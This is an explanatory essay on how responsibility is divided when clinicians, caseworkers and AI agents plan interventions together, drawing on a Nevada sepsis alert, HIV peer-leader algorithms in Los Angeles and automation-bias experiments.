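# Responsibility for decisions that people and AI agents plan together in medicine and social services

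## What these systems are and what "responsible" can mean

Hospitals, child protection agencies and charities use software when deciding whom to treat, investigate or help. Much of this software consists of decision support systems, which give information, scores or recommendations to the people who make the decision. A software agent works out a recommendation or a plan by itself and sometimes carries out parts of it. The same product can be either one, depending on how an organisation sets it up. The process ends with an intervention, which is an action meant to change a person's situation, such as a drug, a visit from a child protection investigator or a place in a housing programme. People can override the software, which means deciding against its recommendation.

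When an intervention does harm, there is rarely a single answer to who is responsible, because many people contributed to the decision and "responsible" has several meanings. A lawyer asking who must pay and a daughter asking who is to blame may both be right even if they name different people.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives his account of what followed. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found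 a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were working poorly, and he warned that the standard infusion might overload her body and fill her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The story depends on Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on a specific case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, relies on the same article and lists the developer of the alert as unknown.

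Nobody was harmed. But suppose Hart had obeyed, the physician had been out of earshot, and the woman's lungs had filled with fluid. Several parties would then have been involved, each controlling a different part of what happened.

The developer, the company or team that builds a system, decided which data the program uses, how high the estimated risk must be to trigger an alert, and how much the alert explains. These choices vary a lot between systems. The sepsis algorithm described in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) monitors more than 150 variables per patient and sends no alert when another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. No public account shows whether the Nevada system had a similar rule or accounted for dialysis.

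The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, here the hospital. It decided who would see the alert and what they had to do about it. An emergency department at the University of California San Diego, for example, sends its sepsis alerts to nurses. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Wardi explains this choice by pointing out that nurses there have at most four patients each, while a physician may have more than a dozen. In Henderson the more important choice was the protocol. The flag meant only that the patient might have sepsis, and the protocol turned that into an order for fluids. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) advise hospitals to guard against this, because a diagnostic tool linked to a mandatory protocol becomes a recommender in practice, even if nobody bought it as one.

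Within the team, the charge nurse could give orders but had not examined the patient. Hart had examined her and could refuse, but had no authority to prescribe something else. The physician had that authority but learned of the problem only by overhearing a quarrel. The patient controlled almost nothing and may well not have known the software existed. In most of the mock consultations that Lawton and colleagues ran with real clinicians and actors as patients, the clinician never mentioned the AI tool.

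### Who does which part of the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a widely used way to describe how people and machines share a task. They divided the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Douer and Meyer (2018) restate this scheme in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, where each function can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. Calling a system "highly automated" therefore doesn't specify which functions are highly automated.

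In Henderson, the software gathered information, presumably from the electronic record, and Hart gathered more by looking at the woman. The software's analysis produced the flag. The protocol and the charge nurse together determined the action, and Hart had to carry it out. A child protection hotline can divide the work in a similar way: software collects a family's past records and turns them into a risk score, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation, and a caseworker visits the family.

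In both examples a human carried out the third function, making the decision, but that fact alone is not very informative. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility a person has when all their information about an event comes through a system. Hart had an independent source, the patient in front of him, and without it he would have had no grounds for refusing. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has. Records leave out how a patient walks, for instance, or how she answers questions.

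Automation also makes work. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that it changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that it can impose new demands for coordination. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated in the same magazine article that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team at his hospital are false positives. Policy there requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.)

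### Where the person comes in

Organisations fit software into a decision in four common ways, which differ in when a person gets involved and what happens if that person does nothing.

In the most familiar arrangement, the clinician or caseworker opens the file, sees the software's advice next to the other facts, and decides. Lawton and colleagues describe a recommendation that the clinician accepts or replaces as the prevalent model in health care. One of the alternatives they compared it with only highlights information, such as the risk of a uterine rupture, without recommending for or against a caesarean. If the clinician ignores the software, it has no effect on the patient. But people often see the advice before they have formed a view, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant.

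When software provides a second opinion, the person makes a judgement first. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram unaided and records a finding before looking at the software's marks. The radiologist can then compare the two, and anyone who later wants to know whether the software changed the decision can check the record. This takes time, which an emergency department may not have.

Under a default with a veto, the software's choice goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so silence has the effect of consent. *Lessons Lost*, MITRE's review of automation in aviation, gives an early description by Endsley and Kiris from 1995, in which the system decides and acts and the human can only veto. A nurse who misses the warning because another patient is vomiting lets the intervention go ahead, whereas under plain advice the same lapse would mean that nobody acted on the recommendation. The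 American Medical Association recognises this arrangement in *CPT Appendix S*, the classification of medical software that it uses for billing codes. The appendix, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, requires software of this type to allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action".

In the remaining arrangement, the agent acts first and its actions are reviewed later. In the AMA's version, the software starts treatment automatically and continues until a physician intervenes. The physician typically judges how treatment is going over many interventions rather than approving each one. Utah has allowed something close to this for prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) set up a 12-month trial with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the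 law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and reviewers look at a random sample of about 10%.

One product can move from one arrangement to another during its life. In the Doctronic trial, the reviewing physician can prevent a bad renewal at the start, but later can mostly only discover one. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a later Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, is also staged, with three phases of physician review. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous.

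The official description of an arrangement can also differ from how it works on the ward. St. Rose Dominican's spokesperson called AI one of many tools that support the judgement of care teams, which makes it sound advisory. But the alert triggered a protocol that the charge nurse insisted on following, so it worked more like a default, and the patient would have received fluids unless Hart resisted.

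### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and later writers on AI have mostly built on his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions for each sense. The altered case, in which the nurse obeys and the patient is hurt, shows how much these senses can differ.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job or position. It is forward-looking, because people have it before anything goes wrong. The hospital had a duty to adopt safe protocols, the charge nurse to get urgent patients seen quickly, and the physician to choose treatment. Porter and colleagues add tests of whether an organisation has assigned a role sensibly, including that the person can perform it and that it does not conflict with the person's other duties. The nurse's role in Henderson fails the second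 test, because he had to follow the protocol and protect his patient, and that day he could not do both.

Causal responsibility concerns how much a party's action contributed to an outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether a party contributed at all with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". One looks for a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the harm, and asks whether the set would still have been enough without the party's action. Here the set includes the alert, the protocol, the charge nurse's order, the nurse's compliance and the woman's failing kidneys. If either the alert or the order is removed, the remaining conditions no longer lead to her being given so much fluid. Both are causes, and the test does not rank them. Douer and Meyer instead treat causal responsibility as a quantity, and they stress that it can be much smaller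 than someone's role implies. A person may have full authority to override a system and still make little difference to what happens.

Software can be a cause in this sense, and it can have tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats AI as a legal person and a program cannot choose to act differently. Some philosophers dispute parts of this reasoning, but in practice the inquiry still has to go on to people and institutions.

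Moral responsibility means being a fair target of praise or blame. On Porter and colleagues' account, a morally responsible party must not only have been a cause but also have been practically able to choose otherwise and able to foresee the consequences. Blame further requires falling short of a duty or of a reasonable standard of care. The nurse in the altered case knew about the catheter, so he could foresee the harm. The real Hart refused, which is decent evidence that refusing was possible, though not that it was easy. The charge nurse had heard the warning and could also foresee the harm, but the physician was out of earshot and could not. The people who wrote the protocol had never met this patient, but they could surely have foreseen that some patients with a sepsis flag would have failing kidneys. In other cases nobody seems to meet both conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility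 gap.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, as *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes of strict and vicarious liability. Under vicarious liability an employer answers for the wrongs of an employee, so the hospital might have to pay for a nurse's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) separates vicarious responsibility from causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of liability. These views can be reconciled, because liability can require that somebody caused the harm without requiring that the same party pay for it. In the real episode, there could be blame without liability. The woman suffered no injury, so there was nothing to compensate, but one can still think that the charge nurse should have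 listened.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use the word to mean deserving blame.) A person can be accountable without being at fault, because they may have to explain a decision that turns out to have been sound. Accountability also depends on who is asking. St. Rose Dominican could decline to discuss the case with a magazine, but if the patient had died, a court or a licensing board would not have had to accept that refusal. The hospital might then have had to explain why its protocol made no exception for dialysis, a question the two nurses were in no position to answer.

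## How a software agent and a team settle on a plan

In Henderson, the hospital had settled its sepsis protocol before the patient arrived, so the nurses could only follow it or refuse. Other teams have more say, because they and a software agent build the plan together over several rounds. In Los Angeles, for example, researchers at the University of Southern California built agents to help shelters and drop-in centres spread information about HIV among homeless young people.

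The centres train a few young people as peer leaders, who then talk to their friends about prevention and testing. Yadav, Wilder and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization* that the centres are short of money and staff, and that a session can take only three or four people because behavioural difficulties make larger groups hard to manage. A centre therefore runs several sessions in a row and must decide each time whom to invite. It usually invites the young people with the most friends in the group.

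### From a friendship network to a list of names

The first agent, HEALER, starts from a map of who is friends with whom. *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016) describes how the young people register with a Facebook application, which links any two of them who are friends there. Many real friendships aren't on Facebook, so the program estimates how likely each unlinked pair is to be friends. Staff help choose how likely a friendship must be to go on the map, and they estimate how likely a person is to pass information to a friend. Both shape the plan before the agent proposes any names.

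HEALER then recommends a group for the first session, and staff can accept it or invite somebody else. During the session, staff ask the participants about their friends. Afterwards, staff report who came and which uncertain friendships turned out to be real. HEALER updates the map and recommends the next group.

In symbols, G₀ is the map at the start, K the number of places in a session and T the number of sessions. In session t the agent picks a group Aₜ of K people, and what staff learn there turns the map into Gₜ. A policy Π is a rule for picking the next group from everything known so far. The problem is to find the policy that maximises

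E[number of people informed after session T], where Aₜ = Π(G₀, A₁, G₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Gₜ₋₁).

E is the average over everything still unknown, such as which doubtful friendships exist and who tells whom. The agent assumes that everyone who attended is informed, but it has no data on who has since heard from a friend. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a series of decisions in which each choice changes a situation that the decision-maker can only partly see.

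A small case can be worked by hand. Take eight young people and two places. A and B are friends with each other, and both are friends with C, D and E. F is friends with G and H, and nobody in one group knows anybody in the other. Suppose a peer leader informs each friend with probability p = 0.5, and ignore whatever those friends pass on. The expected number of people informed by a set S of peer leaders is

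f(S) = |S| + Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over everyone outside S, and n is the number of friends that person has in S.

The popularity method picks A and B because they have four friends each. C, D and E then each have two chances of hearing, so each hears with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and f = 2 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25. If the centre picks A and F instead, the six others have one chance each, and f = 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. The popularity method does worse because A and B share the same friends, so nobody in the second group hears. If F refuses to come, the best partner for A is G or H, with f = 4.5, which is still higher than for A and B. If staff are only 60% sure that F and H are friends, H's chance of hearing from F falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the value of picking A and F falls to 4.8. Staff could find out whether F and H are friends by asking F during the training.

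A team choosing among eight people doesn't need software, but with 150 young people and six places there are about 14 billion possible groups for a single session. HEALER divides the map into as many clusters as there are places and picks one person from each. It simulates the spread of information many times, with different guesses about the doubtful friendships, and averages the results. These shortcuts make it fast enough to use, but there is no guarantee that the chosen group is close to the best. Yadav and colleagues also prove that when information is missing, no method can guarantee a result close to what would be possible with the true map, however much computing power it has.

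HEALER also needs a value for p, which nobody knows. The second agent, DOSIM, uses robust optimisation, looking for a plan that does fairly well whatever the true value is. *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (Wilder, 2018) describes this as a game against nature. The agent picks the peer leaders, nature picks the probabilities, and the agent's score is the expected spread divided by the best spread possible with those probabilities.

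Suppose there is one place and two candidates, X and Y. X has two friends, each of whom has three more friends. Y has four friends who know nobody else. If each informed person has one chance to inform each friend, with probability p of succeeding, then over two steps X informs 1 + 2p + 6p² people on average and Y informs 1 + 4p. If p is 0.1, Y is better, by 1.4 to 1.26. If p is 0.5, X is better, by 3.5 to 3. If p must be one of these two values, always choosing X guarantees 90% of the best result and always choosing Y guarantees 86%. Choosing at random, with a 59% chance of X, guarantees 94% on average. DOSIM can produce plans that randomize in this way, so chance may partly decide who is chosen, and staff would have to explain that to a young person who asks why they were left out.

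### What happened in Los Angeles

Starting in spring 2016, the team ran three pilot studies with 173 young people at two service providers. HEALER chose the peer leaders in the first, DOSIM in the second and the popularity method in the third. A month after the sessions ended, Yadav and colleagues asked everyone who had not been a peer leader whether anyone in the study had talked to them about HIV prevention. About 70% said yes in each of the agents' pilots, compared with about 27% in the popularity pilot. Among those who said yes and had not recently had an HIV test, 37% then took one in the HEALER pilot, 25% in the DOSIM pilot and none in the popularity pilot.

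The friendship maps suggest why. In the popularity pilot, 21% of friendships linked two peer leaders, who both had the information already. The figure was 8% for HEALER and 4% for DOSIM. HEALER also reached every cluster of friends in every session, while the popularity method missed about half of them on average. (DOSIM missed about as many, so its advantage must lie mainly in avoiding overlap.)

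But each method was tried in only one network, with different young people in each, and one group may have been more talkative. Wilder calls the results preliminary. In *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions*, Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues (2018) followed 62 people in an agent's pilot and 55 in the popularity pilot for three months. HIV testing rose by 18.8% in the agent's pilot and 8.1% in the popularity pilot, but by the end only 60% of the participants were still answering the surveys.

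A larger trial followed, using a third algorithm called CHANGE. CHANGE needs friendship data from only about a fifth of the young people and runs on a laptop, whereas DOSIM can take hours or days on a computing cluster. CHANGE assumes that only half of those invited will turn up, and it chooses the next invitations after seeing who did. *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres. CHANGE chose the peer leaders for 253 of them and the popularity method for 209, while 251 had no programme and only answered the surveys. Each centre ran each arm once, with six months between recruitment periods. Peer leaders had four hours of training and seven weeks of short check-ins.

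| Share of participants reporting | CHANGE | Popularity | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom, at the start | 27% | 33% | 22% |
| … after 1 month | 18% | 35% | 21% |
| … after 3 months | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| HIV test in the past six months, at the start | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| … after 1 month | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| … after 3 months | 75% | 74% | 83% |

The odds of anal sex without a condom fell by a third over time in the CHANGE arm, compared with the arm that had no programme (odds ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95). The popularity arm's odds ratio of 0.78 was too uncertain to rule out no effect. CHANGE was ahead of the popularity arm at one month, but by three months the share of participants reporting anal sex without a condom had fallen nine percentage points from the starting level in both arms. The clearest advantage of CHANGE was therefore speed,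 which matters because many homeless young people move on before a three-month programme ends.

HIV testing did not improve more with CHANGE than with no programme. The trial also did not randomise participants individually, the arms differed at the start in characteristics such as housing, and 41% of participants had dropped out by the third month.

These results are for the algorithms' lists. None of the comparisons is between a list that staff had changed and one they had left alone, so we can learn little from them about what staff add to the planning.

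### How people change an agent's plan

The simplest change staff can make to an agent's plan is to swap one recommendation for another. HEALER's developers tested swaps in simulation by replacing some of ten recommended groups with random ones, and found that the agent recovered well. But staff don't choose swaps at random. They know who is in hospital and who has fallen out with whom, and they may also have favourites. A swap also doesn't give the agent the reason for the change, which might apply to later sessions too.

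Another approach is to give the agent a condition that its next plan should meet. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested this with 24 people, using drone surveillance tasks rather than health care. In each of six tasks, a participant saw a plan made by software and then received news that the software could not represent, such as fog over two squares of the map. The participant wrote in ordinary English what the agent should do differently. The researchers translated these instructions by hand into linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a sequence of events ("always", "eventually", "until"), and the software planned again.

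A plan's expected return is its average score under a model that includes the news. On average, the new plans' expected return was 10.2% higher than the originals', but it was still 8.2% below that of the best possible plans. Nine of the 144 instructions brought no improvement, and one of those nine made the plan worse because the participant had misunderstood the news. More than half of the participants had a computer science qualification, which most caseworkers lack, and the hand translation removed a source of error that a real system would have to handle.

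The individual tasks are more informative than the average. In the fog task, many participants drew up a plan that sent a drone on a detour, but their written instruction only ruled out taking photographs in the fog. The software found a shorter route that met it. But in a task with a hostile vessel, the instructions failed to control the drones as people intended, and the software's plans scored lower than the ones people had drawn up themselves. Singh and colleagues believe participants would have corrected the software's plans if they had seen them. A person who contributes a condition has not approved everything the software does to satisfy it, so the revised plan still needs review.

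More recent tools build in that second look through mixed-initiative planning, in which either side can start or change a step. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype from Microsoft in which the user describes a task and the software drafts a list of steps. Each step has a title, details and the name of whoever will carry it out, which can be the user. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing starts until the user accepts the plan. If the plan has to change midway, the user must approve the new one. Actions that cannot be undone, such as uploading a file, also need approval. For doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

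*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in mixing planning with doing. In this tool for scientists, the user assigns each step to themselves or to the agent, runs a few steps, and revises the rest after seeing the results. In a laboratory study, sixteen researchers could steer the agent better than with a strong chat program, and found the tool no harder to use. Seven more used it in their own work for a week. A social worker with such a tool could keep the step of checking which invitees get along and leave the arithmetic to the agent, though nobody in these studies had a client waiting while they edited the plan.

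All of these tools assume one user or a team that wants the same thing, but patients, relatives and clinicians often want different things. In *Rethinking Health Agents*, Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026) propose an agent that would mediate between them. They illustrate it with Alex, a fictional 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease whose doctors prescribe a strict low-salt diet. Alex wants to eat what his friends eat. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but these don't fit the family's budget or cooking, and the clinicians never learn of this. By the next appointment, Alex has followed the diet only occasionally, and there is tension at home.

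The proposed agent would help Alex log his meals and note where the diet is hardest to follow, then summarise this for everyone. At the appointment, it would show how his blood pressure might develop if he kept to the diet more or less closely. The clinician would keep the authority to decide. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the case was realistic, but no such system exists yet. Chung and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility among the parties. If everyone can see the log, a teenager who plays down his lapses at home has a reason to leave out the crisps he ate, and the clinician would then be planning from an incomplete record that looks complete.

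### Where joint planning breaks down

The Los Angeles agents could use only the kinds of facts their developers had provided for. HEALER's model contains who is informed and which friendships exist. A staff member who knows that two of the recommended people had a fight last week can drop one of them, but the model cannot record the fight, so it may recommend the same pair next time. The friendship data can also be unreliable. Wilder points out that someone may have hundreds of Facebook friends whom they barely know. In the later trial, interviewers asked participants in person to name up to ten friends at the centre. Wrong guesses about probabilities seem to do less damage. In simulations, planning with the wrong values reduced HEALER's indirect spread by about 15% on average.

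The software's goal is harder for staff to correct. According to *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (2020), the peer-leader programme was meant to promote behaviours such as condom use and regular HIV testing. HEALER and DOSIM maximise the number of people who receive information, a measure chosen by their developers. The trial's results on testing suggest that people can receive information without changing their behaviour.

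The measure also gives every informed person equal weight, whatever their risk, and doesn't include the value of the training itself. Yet in the trial, peer leaders learned more about HIV than other participants, and their odds of having had a recent test increased. They also earned $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in. A social worker might reasonably want to offer these benefits to an isolated teenager at high risk, but a teenager with few friends would score poorly as a peer leader on the agent's measure. She can override the list for that teenager, but she would need the developers to change what the agent counts as success.

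Staff may also stop contributing. *HEALER*, a short 2016 paper by Yadav, Kamar and colleagues, reports that shelter officials found the agent's choices "very counter-intuitive". People who can't see why a list is good will struggle to notice when it is bad, and the easiest thing is then to send the invitations as proposed. Puzzlement is only one of several causes of such over-reliance. The developers planned to add explanations. They also designed a game to test whether people who couldn't pick the best group themselves could recognise it among four options. If they could, explanations would be less necessary.

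Settings that users rarely see can have a similar effect. Magentic-UI's instructions require the lead agent to try everything it can with the other agents before asking the user for help. That suits someone booking a shuttle bus, but in a clinic it could mean that the doctor hears of a difficulty only after the agents have tried and failed several times to get around it.

### What a record would have to show

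A record could start with the sequence from HEALER's mathematics, G₀, A₁, G₁, A₂ and so on, which lists what the agent had to go on before each session and which group came next. A centre that kept this sequence could reconstruct much of the planning, but it would also need to separate the group the agent recommended from the group staff invited, and to note where each piece of information came from. A fuller record for the shelter might look like this.

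| Entry | Who supplies it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, cut-offs and software version | Developer and centre | Whether the plan aimed at the wrong thing |
| Friendship map and estimates, with the source of each | Staff and young people | Whether a bad list came from bad information |
| Staff's own choice before they see the list | Staff | Whether the agent changed the decision |
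| Recommended group, and any random draw behind it | Software log | What the agent contributed |
| Each change, with name, time and reason | Staff | What the team contributed, and on what grounds |
| Who was invited, who came and what followed | Staff | Whether the centre carried out the plan |

Existing tools record part of how a plan was made. Magentic-UI stores the whole exchange between user and software and periodically saves the agents' state. But its plan lists who will carry out each step, not who added it, so an investigator would have to compare successive versions of the plan to find that out. A click on "Accept" is evidence that the user gave permission, but only weak evidence that they read the plan.

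The staff's own prior choice serves the same purpose as the radiologist's unaided reading of a mammogram. Centres would probably be most tempted to skip this entry, but without it nobody can tell whether staff agreed with the agent or just went along with it. Any measure of how much each party caused has to account for this ambiguity. A centre short of time could ask for a prior choice in only a random sample of sessions.

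Records also carry risks for the people in them. A map of homeless teenagers' friendships, with notes on who has had an HIV test, could do real harm if someone misused it, and HEALER's pilot used identification numbers in place of names. Staff have a different reason to worry, because software logs every change they make and when they made it, while the developers may have chosen the goal years earlier in a meeting that nobody minuted. If the first row of the table is empty, an inquiry will find the social worker's override much more easily than the decision to count only how many people heard the message.

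## Why people accept wrong recommendations

A record that a nurse followed a wrong recommendation doesn't by itself show that following it was a mistake. Even a very good adviser is sometimes wrong, so someone who gives the advice the weight it deserves will sometimes follow it into an error. Automation bias means giving advice more weight than it deserves, so recognising it requires knowing how much weight the advice deserved.

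### How far a recommendation should move a decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to sort uncertain evidence into two categories. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies it to a person aided by an alarm. The person must decide whether a case is a "signal", such as a patient with sepsis, or "noise", a patient without it. The two can be hard to tell apart, since some patients with sepsis look fairly well and some with flu look very ill.

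Sensitivity (d′) measures how well somebody can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations, and at d′ = 0 the person can only guess. The response criterion (β) is how strongly the evidence must favour a signal before the person acts. With β = 3, a clinician treats for sepsis only if the findings are at least three times as likely in a septic patient as in another patient. The best criterion is

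β* = (1 − P)/P × (V(TN) − V(FP)) / (V(TP) − V(FN)).

P is the share of patients who have sepsis, and the V's are the values of the four possible results: leaving a patient without sepsis untreated (true negative, TN), treating one needlessly (false positive, FP), treating a septic patient (true positive, TP) and missing one (false negative, FN). The criterion should be strict when sepsis is rare, and lenient when a missed case is much worse than a needless treatment. After an alert, the clinician should set P to the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and without an alert, to the share of unflagged patients who do.

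Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software flags 160 of them along with 80 of the other 800. Suppose also that missing a case is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A clinician should treat when her findings are more than β* times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without it. When she works alone, β* is the odds against sepsis (4) multiplied by the harm of needless treatment relative to a missed case (¼), which equals 1. After an alert, two in three patients have sepsis and β* drops to 0.125, so she should treat unless the findings are more than eight times as likely in a patient without sepsis. If the software does not flag the patient, β* rises to 4.5, because only 40 of the 760 unflagged patients have sepsis.

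| | Clinician alone | With software, best criteria | Obeying the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients treated, of 200 | 155 | 173 | 160 |
| Others treated needlessly, of 800 | 181 | 88 | 80 |
| Needless treatments among the 80 false alerts | 18 | 59 | 80 |
| Septic patients treated among the 40 without an alert | 31 | 16 | 0 |

Using the best criteria for deciding whom to treat, the clinician accepts 59 of the 80 false alerts and misses 24 of the 40 septic patients whom the software failed to flag. She would have made far fewer errors in both groups without the software. But if a missed case counts as four points and a needless treatment as one, using the software lowers her total error score over all 1,000 patients from about 360 to 195. Anyone who investigated only the software's errors would wrongly conclude that she accepts its recommendations without judging them herself.

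Obeying every alert is automation bias, because she ignores her own evidence even when it is strong enough to outweigh the alert. Her total is about 240, which is worse than she could manage but better than she would get working alone. Good average results therefore don't prove that people are using a system well.

As software becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become harder to catch. If it flagged 95% of septic patients and only 2% of the others, the clinician should treat after an alert unless her findings were about 47 times as likely in a patient without sepsis as in one with it. She would then accept 97% of the false alerts, though there would be only 16 of them.

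These calculations assume that the clinician's evidence is independent of the software's. If both come from the same chart, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and an alert should change her estimate less. The good and harm a treatment could do also matter as much as the probabilities. In Henderson, Adam Hart found that his patient had a catheter. It was weak evidence about whether she had sepsis, but it meant that a large infusion might hurt her even if she did. If the fluids would do more harm than good whether or not she had sepsis, even a perfectly reliable alert would not justify them.

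Many experiments use a simpler measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the clinician with the best criteria over-relies 59 times without misjudging the odds. The definition is useful for counting errors, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone reasoned badly.

### Commission and omission errors

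In some experiments, it is obvious how much weight people should give the software. *Automation*, an older report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right, so they should have given the aid no weight whenever the two disagreed.

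The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it handled about 89% of events correctly, compared with 84% for those without it. But on the six events the aid failed to announce, students who had it made more omission errors, handling only 65% correctly, compared with 97% for those without it. They also made commission errors by following about four of the six wrong instructions.

Knowable Magazine gives the example of a brain scan on which the software misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 mammograms. In cases where the software had missed the finding, the share of cancers detected was 32% higher among unaided radiologists than among those using the software. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers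 suggested that vendors should focus on reducing such misses, since radiologists may dismiss false marks. This makes some sense, because a false mark at least directs the radiologist to a spot she can check.

Radiologists sometimes accept false marks. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of five radiologists in which several pairings of a radiologist with an AI system were less accurate on lung nodules and on fluid around the lungs, because they reported more findings that weren't there. Experience protects radiologists only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5%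 when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan for the study *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the programs can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Doctors with this training might be expected to resist wrong recommendations.

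Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for listing three possible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing among them, and proposing next steps. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the answers.

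Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those exposed to the planted errors scored 73.3%. In the preprint, the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

Only three of the second group's six recommendations were altered, so if those cases accounted for the whole loss, the loss was about 28 points in each. The effect was probably larger among the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, since some never did. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from wrong recommendations, and whether it helped at all is unknown because everyone in the trial had taken it.

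### Would any wrong information do the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any inaccurate information has this effect. A wrong laboratory report would presumably have lowered the scores too, and few people would call that automation bias. The trial cannot show whether they are right, because no group received the same errors from a human source.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that made that comparison. The researchers gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system and some to a radiologist. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under both labels. This supports the objection, at least for advice on reading an image. The result is still a concern for hospitals, because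 the physicians could not filter out the bad advice in either case.

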